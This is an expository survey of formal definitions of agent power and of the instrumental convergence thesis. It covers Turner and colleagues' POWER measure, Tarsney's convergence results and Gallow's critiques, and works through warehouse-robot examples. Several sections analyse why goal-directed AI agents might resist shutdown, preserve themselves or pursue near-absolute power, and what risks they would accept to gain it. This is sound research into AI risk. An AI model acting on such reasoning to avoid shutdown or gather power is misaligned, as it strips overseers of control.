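# Formal measures of agent power and the requirements proposed for highly powerful agents

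## What power means and how agents are modelled

An agent's power, in the broadest sense, is its ability to bring about outcomes. Political theorists have argued over the definition since at least Hobbes. Economists, voting theorists and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have tried to define power in a way that can be calculated, partly to say exactly what a very powerful agent should be required to do.

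Suppose two robots work in the same warehouse. On Monday, each moves forty pallets from aisle 4 to the loading bay by the same route and at the same speed, so their movement logs are identical. But the building's control system accepts only one command from the first robot, which opens the aisle door, while it accepts any command from the second, including commands to open the outer gate, stop the lifts or send the other robots to another floor. The second robot could do far more than the first on Tuesday, and it already had that extra power on Monday, even though the logs showed no difference.

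Power in this sense is an ability, and a record of conduct is poor evidence of it. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) tests for power by asking whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. By this test, the second robot has power over the outer gate, even though it had no reason to open the gate on Monday. Abizadeh's example is John Stuart Mill, who deplored the arbitrary power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill may never have used that power, but he had it because he would have got his way if he had wanted to, and he could not give it up without a change in the law.

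### Power to and power over

The second robot can open a gate and can also send other robots away. The ability to open the gate is an example of *power to*, an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, regardless of what it wants. The ability to send other robots away is also an example of *power over*, an agent's ability to affect what another agent does or what happens to that agent.

The encyclopedia entry *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the long history of both notions. Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to obtain some future good. Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. For Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Some theorists treat "power over" as one variety of "power to", since imposing one's will is itself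 a capacity. Others, including Hanna Pitkin, think the two concepts are fundamentally different and that merging them is a mistake.

Formal work can often avoid this dispute by asking whom an outcome concerns. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) starts from the set of outcomes an agent can bring about. It defines freedom as the agent's influence over outcomes that matter to her, and power over others as her influence over outcomes that matter to someone else. Suppose three people choose from three objects in a fixed order. The first can have any of the three. The second gets his favourite unless she takes it, in which case he gets his second favourite. She therefore has power over him, while his choice never changes what she gets. Power over someone in this sense doesn't require ill will, and the person under it may welcome it.

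### Resources, influence, luck and intelligence

Power is different from a resource, though people often speak as if it were one. The second robot's access code is a resource. If an operator changes the code on Monday night, the robot still has the old code but can no longer do anything with it. *Feminist Perspectives on Power* reports Iris Marion Young's objection to treating power as something individuals possess in larger or smaller amounts. She argued that power is a relation, and that counting what individuals hold hides the institutions behind it. Her objection is a useful warning for anyone who assigns numbers to power, because each number describes an agent in a particular situation and changes when the situation does.

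An agent can influence what happens without exercising power. In one of Abizadeh's cases, a man takes out his wallet to give alms and is robbed because of it. He helped to cause the robbery, but he did not exercise power in bringing it about. A would-be leader who orders her followers to march and is loudly refused also has an effect without exercising power.

People can also get what they want without power. A citizen who has no vote but always agrees with the majority gets the result she wants at every election, but the majority would still win if she changed her mind. The political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding call this luck, and they extend the term to people who benefit from the structure of society without acting. Abizadeh disagrees about some of those people. In his view, a mafia godfather whose henchmen carry out his wishes before he states them has a great deal of power,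 because they would act differently if he wanted something different. This disagreement affects the choice of model, since a model that varies only the agent's actions leaves what the henchmen do unprompted out of the godfather's power, whereas a model that varies his wishes includes it.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) explicitly separates such abilities from success in achieving objectives. A superb planner in a locked cell may achieve very little, and Carlsmith notes that a single human without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Formal models usually set intelligence aside by assuming that the agent finds the best plan available to it. They therefore measure the most an agent could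 achieve in its situation, which is an upper limit on what a less skilful agent would achieve.

### Three models of an agent

A **decision tree** is a branching diagram of what could happen. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, the branches at each chance node have fixed probabilities, and every path ends in a final outcome. Suppose the second robot can load a parcel onto a van to York or keep it for the evening lorry. If the lorry comes, which has probability 0.8, the robot can label the parcel for Leeds or for Hull. If the lorry does not come, the parcel goes to York on a later van.

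A *strategy* specifies what the agent does at every choice node. The strategy and the tree together determine a *lottery*, a probability distribution over final outcomes. Taking the van gives York for certain. Waiting and choosing Leeds gives Leeds with probability 0.8 and York with 0.2, while waiting and choosing Hull gives Hull with probability 0.8 and York with 0.2. The robot can also randomise by waiting and tossing a coin to choose between the two labels, which gives 0.4 Leeds, 0.4 Hull and 0.2 York. Its *option set* is the set of all lotteries it can obtain, which does not include Leeds for certain.

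A *utility function* represents what the robot wants by giving each outcome a number between 0 and 1. If Leeds is worth 1, York 0.5 and Hull 0, the van has an expected utility of 0.5 and waiting for Leeds has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If York is worth 1, Hull 0.5 and Leeds 0, the van has an expected utility of 1 and the best that waiting can offer is 0.6. The option set is the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on what the robot wants. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses this framework and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He grants that this is a substantive assumption about how agents choose, though it places no limit on how they rank outcomes.

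Trees suit problems that end, so the usual model for an agent that keeps acting is a **Markov decision process** (MDP), in which the agent moves between states by taking actions, with known transition probabilities. Suppose the robot has four states: dock, corridor, bay and off. From the dock it can stay, enter the corridor or switch itself off. From the corridor it can go on to the bay, where it can remain. Once off, it stays off. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, and a *reward function* assigns each state a number, which the agent receives at each step it spends there.

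Since the process may never end, rewards need weights. The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which value is multiplied for each step of delay. The value of a state under a policy is then

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the next state and so on (with an average taken if the moves are uncertain). The *value function* lists this figure for every state, and the *optimal value* of a state is the highest figure that any policy achieves from it.

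Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.6 for each step at the dock, 1 for each step at the bay, and 0 in the corridor or the off state. With γ = 0.9, staying at the dock forever is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Going to the bay and staying there is worth 0.6 for the current step, 0 for the corridor, and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 for the bay, for a total of 8.7. With γ = 0.5, the same two policies are worth 1.2 and 1.1, so staying at the dock is better. The better policy switches at γ = 0.6. The discount rate alone can therefore change what an agent has reason to do.

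In an MDP, the counterpart to a lottery is a policy's profile of discounted visits to each state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses these profiles to describe what a policy yields. At γ = 0.9, the trip to the bay amounts to 1 visit to the dock, 0.9 to the corridor and 8.1 to the bay. Multiplying these by the states' rewards and adding the results gives 8.7 again. The robot can choose among several profiles from the dock but has only one from the off state, because every policy does the same thing there.

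In an MDP, a goal has to take the form of rewards added up over time, so an aim such as "pass through the corridor exactly once" does not fit unless the states record the past. Tarsney prefers trees partly because they allow any utility function over final outcomes.

In both models so far, other agents can appear only as part of the surroundings. A **game form** gives them choices of their own. It is a game without the players' preferences. *Power in Game Forms* (Miller, 2007) defines it more exactly as a function from combinations of strategies to outcomes. *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) gives a small example in which two robots, a and b, send commands to a warehouse gate at the same moment, and a has the higher authority. The cells show where the gate ends up.

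| | b sends "open" | b sends "close" |
|---|---|---|
| a sends "open" | open | open |
| a sends "close" | closed | closed |
| a sends "delegate" | open | closed |

Robot a can guarantee either result, but robot b can guarantee neither because a may overrule it. If the delegate command is faulty and always closes the gate, each robot can still guarantee the same results as before, but a can no longer leave the decision to b. A list of what each robot can guarantee does not capture this difference, so Chen and colleagues record exactly which outcomes each action leaves possible.

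Researchers disagree about whether a measure of power should take preferences into account. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, argue that power is a generic ability that depends only on the game form. Basteck and Lojkine reply that one can hold the other players' preferences fixed and vary only the agent's own, which still tests what the agent *could* get. In the gate example, if a does not care about the gate and always delegates, the rules alone guarantee b nothing, but given a's indifference b decides every time. The two approaches answer different questions, and b has power under the second only while a remains indifferent.

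All three models are limited because they give an agent only the abilities that the modeller has put in. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of a man whose garden sprinkler breaks. In a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, he can now do nothing, though in reality he can still walk around his garden.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

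Much of the interest in measuring the power of artificial agents goes back to an informal argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess, and more energy and matter would help it play more.

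The standard form of the idea is Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that certain means would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He notes that these are not always useful. For instance, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and one that arrives after its rivals have taken everything may gain nothing by trying to expand. The thesis also does not specify which particular actions an agent would take.

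Survival and resources look like forms of power, and later writers restated the thesis as a claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. This version is hard to assess in words. Carlsmith defines power as roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, which makes it nearly a truism that power is useful. The substantive question is which concrete things count as power in a given environment, and for how large a share of possible goals. Sceptics had attributed the whole worry to people projecting human motives onto machines. Turner and colleagues wanted a definition precise enough to prove or refute the claim without appealing to such motives. The matter was still open in 2025, when Tarsney found no satisfactory general formalisation of the claim.

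### What a requirement can govern

A requirement on a powerful agent may concern how much power the agent holds, how it uses that power, or what happens to the power of others. An operator could reduce the second warehouse robot's power by shortening the list of commands that the control system accepts from it. Alternatively, the operator could leave the list unchanged and restrict how the robot uses its power, for example by requiring it never to open the outer gate at night. A rule that the robot must never lock the staff out of the control system would protect the staff's power, whatever else the robot does.

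An agent can satisfy one such requirement and fail another. If Mill never used his legal power over his wife, he met any reasonable rule about its use, but she was still subject to that power, a condition some political philosophers call domination. A robot with a very short list of commands could still jam the only gate and reduce what everyone else can do.

One agent can also gain power without another losing any. Miller distinguishes changes to a game form that make some players more powerful and others less powerful from changes that do not. Repairing the faulty delegate command at the warehouse gate gives robot b a chance to decide, and robot a can still guarantee everything it could before. Transferring the higher authority from a to b would give b both guarantees and leave a with none.

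## Comparing sets of options without knowing the agent's goals

An operator comparing the power of two robots may not know either robot's goals. The operator can then compare only the robots' option sets. Economists faced the same problem when they tried to measure a person's freedom of choice, and one of their early answers was to count the options.

### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu showed in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) that three plausible axioms imply that sets must be ranked by how many options they contain. Under the no-choice axiom, all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves anything to choose. Under monotonicity, two options offer more freedom than either alone. Under independence, adding the same new option to two sets never changes which offers more freedom.

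Suppose one robot can send a parcel to York or Leeds, and another can send it to Hull or Bristol. {York} and {Hull} offer equal freedom by the no-choice axiom, and adding Leeds to both makes {York, Leeds} equal to {Hull, Leeds}. {Leeds} and {Bristol} are equal by the same axiom, and adding Hull to both makes {Hull, Leeds} equal to {Hull, Bristol}. So the two robots have equal freedom. If the first robot can also send parcels to Derby, it has more freedom than the second, because {York, Derby} offers more freedom than {York} by monotonicity and adding Leeds to both preserves the order. The same steps work for finite sets of any size, so the set with more options always offers more freedom.

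The main objection is that near-duplicates then count as much as real alternatives. By the no-choice axiom, a commuter who can only take a blue bus has as much freedom as one who can only take a train. By independence, they remain equally free if both can also take a red bus. Yet when the red bus is stuck, only the train is useful, because the blue bus is stuck too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a similar objection to counting arguments in MDPs by replacing an agent's single off state with a large network of equally harmless states.

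Counting also gives full weight to options that nobody would ever take. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu therefore count only *essential* options, those whose removal would reduce freedom. On one interpretation, an option is essential if a reasonable person might rank it best in the set. Puppe and Xu compare two sets by combining them, finding the essential options in the combined set, and checking which of the original sets contains more of these.

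This rule can rank sets of options in a cycle. In an example adapted from Puppe and Xu, three slow vans leave for York at different times, an express van goes to York whenever anyone asks, one van goes to Leeds, and one goes to Hull. The rule ranks the three slow vans above the Leeds and Hull vans, by three to two, and the Leeds and Hull vans above the express, by two to one. But it ranks the express above the three slow vans, by one to zero, because nobody has a use for a slow van when the express is available. Puppe and Xu conclude that a ranking of freedom needs more information than a list of essential options contains.

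### Flexibility and diversity

The missing information might concern what a person could later come to want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. He assumed that a person likes a set at least as much as any of its subsets, and he allowed the union of two sets to be strictly better than either. Under a further consistency condition, he proved, such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. In the simplest case, the value of a set A is

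V(A) = the sum, over possible future tastes s, of p(s) × (the highest value of any option in A according to s)

where p(s) is the probability of taste s.

Suppose a dispatcher must book vans today and will learn tomorrow whether a parcel should go to York or Leeds. She thinks each is equally likely, and values the right destination at 1 and the wrong one at 0. One van, to either city, is worth 0.5 to her. A van to each city is worth 1, but two vans to York are worth only 0.5. An extra option adds value only if she might turn out to prefer it to all the others, so exact duplicates add nothing and near-duplicates add little.

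*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to sets of lotteries and represents each possible future taste by an expected-utility preference. With lotteries, a person's preferences over sets determine the set of possible future tastes essentially uniquely, which they do not in Kreps's model. The paper also allows a person to prefer a smaller set in some situations, as someone on a diet might prefer a menu without dessert.

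Another reply to the duplicates objection is to measure how different the options are. In *Diversity*, a handbook chapter, Nehring and Puppe describe a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu to divide a set into groups of similar options and count the smallest number of groups needed. The red and blue buses together then count once, and the train counts once. But this method ignores degrees of similarity.

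Nehring and Puppe's *A Theory of Diversity* (2002) scores a set by adding up the weights of all the attributes that at least one member has, counting each attribute once. Suppose a whale and a rhinoceros share the attribute "mammal", with a weight of 2, and each also has attributes of its own with a total weight of 3. A shark's attributes have a total weight of 5, and it shares none of them with the others. Each animal alone scores 5. The whale and the shark together score 10, but the whale and the rhinoceros score only 8 because "mammal" counts once. Likewise, adding a blue bus to a set containing just a red bus raises the score only by the weight of being blue.

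This formula is closely related to Kreps's. Each attribute can be treated as a possible future taste, under which options with the attribute are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. The best option in a set is then worth 1 if any option in the set has the attribute, and 0 otherwise. If the probability of each taste is proportional to the attribute's weight, Kreps's formula gives the diversity score, up to a constant factor. Nehring (1999) used the mathematics connecting the two formulas to give a simple proof of Kreps's theorem.

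The diversity of a set of options cannot, in general, be calculated from the differences between pairs of options. In an example adapted from Nehring and Puppe, one robot controls four switches and can leave them in any of the patterns 0000, 0011, 1010 and 0110. Another robot can produce 0000, 0011, 1010 and 1001. In each list, any two patterns differ at exactly two switches, so comparing pairs cannot distinguish the robots. But the first robot can change every switch, while the other can never turn on the second switch.

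The attribute method handles this case, but it needs a weight for every possible attribute. With 20 options there are more than a million possible attributes, since any non-empty group of options might have something in common. Nehring and Puppe reduce the number by assuming a structure, such as a biological taxonomy or an ordering along a line. Someone still has to decide which attributes matter and how much, which an observer doesn't know when the agent's goals are unknown.

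### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney compares option sets without assuming that the agent's goals are known. In his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. If a parcel can arrive in York, Leeds or Hull, each lottery over these three outcomes corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certain arrival in one city, and the centre represents a probability of 1/3 for each. An option set is a region of this triangle. An agent that can obtain two lotteries can also randomise between them, so the region contains the straight line between any two of its points.

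Tarsney then offers four ways for one branch of a decision tree to give more power than another. *Inclusion* holds when the first branch offers every lottery the second does and some others. *Interiority* requires the second branch's region to lie inside the first's without touching its boundary. The other two relations apply the same tests after relabelling the outcomes. Under *permuted inclusion*, for example, a choice between York and Leeds gives more power than the certainty of Hull, because swapping the labels "Hull" and "York" turns the single option into one of the pair.

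To ask whether agents would pursue power in any of these senses, Tarsney defines a *random agent*. It maximises expected utility, chooses at random when options tie, and has a utility function drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- The distribution is *symmetric*: swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probability unchanged, so a liking for York is exactly as probable as the same liking for Hull.
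- It is *regular*, which rules nothing out in advance. Any range of utility functions with non-zero volume has some chance of occurring.
- The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would in effect have no goals.

A relation is *weakly* convergent if a random agent, offered two branches, is at least as likely to take the one that gives more power as the other. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to take the branch that gives more power, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent takes that branch with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. The table gives Tarsney's results for cases where one branch gives strictly more power than the other.

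| Relation | Strongest form of convergence | A random agent takes the more powerful branch |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | strict | with probability above 1/2 |
| Interiority | absolute | with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | weak | with probability at least 1/2 |
| Permuted interiority | strict | with probability above 1/2 |

**Inclusion.** The larger option set is never worse, since the agent can still choose anything in the smaller one. To see that it is sometimes strictly better, take a lottery that only the larger set contains. Because the smaller region has no dents, a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than three outcomes) can separate it from this lottery. The direction across the line corresponds to a utility function under which the extra lottery is better than everything in the smaller set. The same is true for slightly different utility functions, so regularity ensures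 that such preferences have a positive probability. In all other cases the agent is indifferent between the two sets and tosses a coin, so overall it is more likely to choose the larger set.

For example, suppose that one branch leads only to York and the other allows a choice between York and Leeds. If exact ties between the two cities have probability zero, the agent prefers Leeds half the time and takes the second branch. The other half of the time it prefers York, which it can reach either way, so it takes each branch equally often. It therefore takes the second branch with probability 3/4. Convergence is strict but not absolute, because agents that prefer York gain nothing from the extra option.

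**Interiority.** If the smaller set lies wholly inside the larger one, any lottery in the smaller set can be changed slightly without leaving the larger set. An agent that does not value all outcomes equally can therefore take its best lottery from the smaller set and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The new lottery is strictly better and still in the larger set.

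Suppose the first branch gives each city a probability of 1/3, while the second lets the robot raise any one city to 1/2 and leave the other two at 1/4 each. A robot that values York at 1, Leeds at 0.5 and Hull at 0 gets an expected value of 0.5 from the first branch and 0.625 from the second. Even if a failed attempt to reach the second branch would send the parcel to Hull, the robot would still try as long as the chance of failure was below 1/5.

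By symmetry, a random agent is equally likely to prefer an option set or a relabelled copy of it, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive. Permuted inclusion is therefore weakly convergent. It isn't strictly convergent, because the extra lotteries may be useful only to agents that would have chosen that branch anyway. In Tarsney's example, the upper branch gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while the lower branch offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower pair, so the lower branch gives more power under permuted inclusion. But a random agent is equally likely to choose either branch, because agents that prefer the first outcome to the second choose the upper branch and those with the opposite preference choose the lower.

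Permuted interiority restores the advantage. Consider an agent that values an option set and its relabelled copy equally. If a larger set surrounds the copy with room to spare, this agent strictly prefers the larger set to both. So do agents that very slightly prefer the original to the copy. These agents break what would otherwise be an even split, which makes convergence strict. It is not absolute, since a branch that gives York a probability of 0.8 will still attract agents that care mainly about York, even if the alternative gives Leeds about 0.8 and lets them adjust the odds a little. (Tarsney's own counterexample doesn't quite work, because its larger option set is a line between two outcomes, which has no interior in the space of all lotteries. His conclusion is still right.)

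### Why no complete ranking can work

All four relations leave many pairs of branches unranked. Tarsney proves that no numerical measure of power can fill these gaps by always predicting which branch a random agent is more likely to take, and an example with three outcomes is enough to show why.

Suppose a robot must choose between two control panels. The first lets it rule out any one of three cities, leaving each of the other two with a probability of 1/2. The second lets it raise any one city to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. Now compare a robot that is satisfied by two of the cities with a robot that is satisfied by only one, where a satisfactory city is worth 1 and any other is worth 0.

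| | Rule out one city | Raise one city to 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by two cities | 1 | 4/5 |
| Satisfied by only one city | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily satisfied robot takes the first panel, because it can then rule out the one bad city and be certain to succeed. The other robot takes the second. Both patterns are consistent with knowing nothing about *which* cities a robot likes, since either pattern can apply to any of the cities with equal probability.

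A distribution that contained only one of these patterns would break the regularity condition. A distribution can meet the condition by placing 99 per cent of its probability on utilities very close to the first pattern and spreading the remaining 1 per cent over all utility functions. An agent whose utility function is drawn from this distribution takes the first panel at least 99 per cent of the time. Under a similar distribution built around the second pattern, the agent takes the second panel at least 99 per cent of the time. Any complete ranking must either place one panel above the other or rank them equally, and in each case at least one of these two distributions contradicts it.

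Tarsney considers a natural candidate for a complete measure, which is the highest probability the agent can give to an event, averaged over all events. An event is any set of outcomes, so there are eight here, including the empty one. With the first panel, the robot can give each single city a probability of 1/2 and each pair of cities a probability of 1, for an average of 0.69. With the second, it can give each single city 3/5 and each pair 4/5, for an average of 0.65. The first panel therefore ranks higher on this measure, but a robot that wants only one particular city chooses the second.

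Different goals call for different kinds of power. An agent that likes most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants to make one of the few good ones more likely. If the best city is worth 1 and the worst 0, the choice of panel depends on whether the middle city is worth more than 1/3. Assuming a particular distribution over goals gives a probability for each choice. For example, if each city's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a random agent chooses the first panel with probability 2/3. But this probability depends on how the goals came about, which can't be inferred from the option sets.

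### The charge that the results are trivial

Gallow warns in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, it is useful in the same sense as "cost-free birthday candles", but the usefulness of such candles doesn't show that advanced AI systems are likely to collect them. Gallow was criticizing a definition of power relative to the agent's own ends, which is not Tarsney's definition. Still, Tarsney accepts that a similar worry applies to inclusion and interiority, which also seem obviously good to have.

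Tarsney replies that the results are elementary but still informative. They imply that some agents would accept a loss or risk to gain power, and that under interiority every agent with goals would accept at least a small one. How much risk an agent would accept depends on its utilities. In the example, the robot can try to raise the probability of any one city from 1/3 to 1/2, but ends up in the worst city if it fails. The highest chance of failure it would accept ranges from 1/9 if it likes two cities equally to 1/3 if it likes only one.

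He also argues that the results support more specific claims about instrumental convergence. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power. An agent can always ignore free information, so receiving it cannot shrink the agent's option set. The case for resources such as money and computing power is weaker, because it depends on the assumption that they help with every possible goal.

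Gallow has other objections that are harder to answer in this way. More options take more effort to consider, and having more than others may cause resentment, so a person can reasonably prefer fewer. Trying to become a billionaire also isn't necessarily rational, even if being one might help most people achieve their aims, because the attempt takes time and is likely to fail. Tarsney's model can include such drawbacks in the final outcomes, but then the branch with more options may no longer contain everything the simpler one offered. He concedes that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely hold exactly.

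The difficulty is greater if an outcome is a full description of what happened, including what the agent chose. Gallow thinks this is the right way to describe real decisions, since an agent may care about how it reaches a result. No outcome available after one choice is then available after another. For example, a robot that survives cannot bring about the history in which it was destroyed. Inclusion and interiority therefore never apply. Permuted interiority fails too, because each branch excludes some outcomes and so has no interior in the full space of lotteries. Only permuted inclusion can still rank the branches, and it guarantees no more than even odds.

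Even so, Gallow finds some convergence under this description. Suppose an agent with random desires sees five prizes on successive days and can take only one. Taking the first prize ends the game, while waiting keeps the other four available. If no two prizes tie, the first is the agent's favourite with probability 1/5, so it waits with probability 4/5. Gallow calls this a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but he denies that it is a bias towards survival. He imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If the agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, most of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

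### Absolute power

Tarsney thinks his results are most predictive when an agent could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. In the three-city example, the option set is then the whole triangle. No other option set is better for any expected-utility maximiser. The robot that likes two cities and the robot that likes one rank the control panels differently, but each would get a utility of 1 from absolute power, so neither would prefer a panel to it.

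The acceptable risks are also larger. A robot that would otherwise face equal odds of York, Leeds and Hull, and values them at 1, 0.5 and 0, would accept up to a 1/2 chance of Hull to gain absolute power, but only up to 1/5 to gain the ability to raise the probability of one city to 1/2. If it cared only about York, it would accept up to 2/3 for absolute power.

An agent probably can't bring about whichever outcome it chooses with certainty, especially if outcomes are very detailed. But an agent's expected utility changes gradually as its option set changes, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power. Suppose a robot can give any city a probability of 0.95, with the remainder split equally between the other two. The robot that likes only one city gets an expected utility of 0.95, far more than either panel offers. The robot that likes two cities gets 0.975, slightly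 less than the 1 it would get from the panel that rules out a city. Some agents will therefore still prefer a more limited kind of control that suits their goals, but it gives them only slightly more expected utility than near-absolute power.

How well these results predict behaviour depends on the situations agents will face. If a future AI system has a good chance of near-absolute power, Tarsney expects most possible goals to favour taking it, unless the system's prospects are already very good or the attempt has serious downsides. The results predict much less about a system that is one of many in a world where nobody can get close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out other things worth having. An agent might also intrinsically dislike seeking power, in which case no amount of power is certain to attract it. One agent can also have absolute power in this sense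 without reducing anyone else's, since every member of a sufficiently deferential group ordering a pizza could have it at the same time.

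## Power as the average value an agent can attain

Option sets alone cannot give a complete ranking of power, because agents with different goals want different kinds of control. Turner and colleagues get one by adding a probability distribution over goals. They measure an agent's power in a state as the average value it could attain from there across goals drawn from that distribution. They call this measure POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word.

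### How the measure works

Averaging a state's optimal value, the most that any policy achieves from it, over many reward functions gives a rough measure of how well placed the agent is there, but this average has two faults. It counts the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer affect, and it tends to grow without limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the present state's reward and rescale what remains:

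POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s under R. The rewards after the present step have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying the weighted sum of these rewards by (1 − γ)/γ therefore gives a weighted average reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

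In an example adapted from Turner and colleagues, a warehouse robot at a junction can switch itself off permanently, turn left to a charger, or turn right into a room with two parking spots. At the charger, it can stay or drive up a ramp, from which it must immediately roll back. In the room, it can stay in either spot or move between them. It cannot return to the junction after any of these choices. An observer who knows nothing about the robot's goal draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

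Once the robot is off, it gets the same reward at every step. That reward is a uniform draw, which averages 1/2, so the robot's POWER is 1/2. A parked robot can go to whichever of the two spots has the higher reward and stay there. The higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the parked robot's POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate.

If the robot starts at the charger, its best policy is to go up and down the ramp forever when the ramp has the higher reward, and to stay at the charger otherwise. Either way, it gets the higher of the two rewards on odd-numbered steps, for an average of 2/3. On even-numbered steps it is at the charger in both cases, where the reward averages 1/2. Each even step counts γ times as much as the step before it, so POWER at the charger is the weighted average (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

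| The robot is | What it can do from then on | POWER at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| off | nothing | 0.50 |
| at the charger | stay, or go up and down the ramp | 0.61 |
| in a parking spot | stay, or use the other spot | 0.67 |

POWER is highest in a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there. With n states and uniformly distributed rewards, this maximum is n/(n + 1), so each additional state adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6, and the tenth adds less than 1/100. Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states lead to each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A move that the agent can immediately undo therefore barely changes its POWER if the agent is patient (γ close to 1).

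The discount rate γ can change which robot has more POWER. Suppose another robot must go through a passage without stopping before it can choose one of three rooms to stay in. Its POWER is 1/2 + γ/4, because the average reward is 1/2 in the passage and 3/4 in the best of the three rooms. A parked robot, which has two spots available immediately, has a POWER of 2/3, so it has more POWER than the other robot when γ is below 2/3 and less when γ is above 2/3.

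An action *seeks* POWER compared with another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER as those the other leads to. This is a comparison between two actions at one moment, not a trait of the agent, so a robot can seek POWER on one step and give it up on the next.

### What "most" goals means

The ranking also depends on the distribution over goals. If an observer is certain that the robot gets a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state has a POWER of 1, and the charger and parking spots have 0. Turner and colleagues wanted to show that parking still gives more power than shutdown in some sense, without having to defend one distribution. So they consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states, and compare how many reassignments give parking more POWER with how many give shutdown more.

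Suppose that one of the six states in the example (the junction, off, the charger, the ramp and the two spots) has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, which gives six possible reward functions. A parked robot has more POWER than one that is off under the two functions that place the reward at a spot, and less under the one that places it at the off state. Both robots have 0 POWER under the other three.

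In the same comparison between the parking spot and the charger, two reward functions give the parking spot a higher value and two give the charger a higher value. But if two of the six states have a reward of 1, there are 15 reward functions. The parking spot has the higher value under seven of them, the charger under five, and the two are tied under three. The charger falls short in some close cases because the robot can only be on the ramp every other step.

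The set of all reassignments of a reward function is its *orbit*. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favor it as favor the other state. The same definition works for distributions over reward functions. If rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID), swapping states leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit contains only that distribution and the ranking holds for it. Therefore, no other IID distribution would reverse the order in the table.

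Each comparison is between two states. The reward functions that rank the charger above shutdown need not be the ones that rank parking above the charger, so the comparisons do not show that most reward functions produce the whole ranking. Every reassignment also counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to give an agent that goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this equal weighting in a footnote, and much of the later dispute is about it.

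### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

The central result on POWER is that a state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer, for most distributions and at every discount rate. Here, a state has more options than another if, after swapping some pairs of states, everything worth doing from the other state is also possible from it. "Worth doing" excludes policies that are never uniquely best, such as moving back and forth between the two parking spots.

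The swap is also the main step in the proof. In the example, it exchanges the charger with one parking spot and the ramp with the other. Any distribution that gives the charger more POWER than the parking spot it is swapped with turns into one that gives the charger less. Different distributions turn into different ones, so at least as many distributions give more POWER to that parking spot as give more to the charger.

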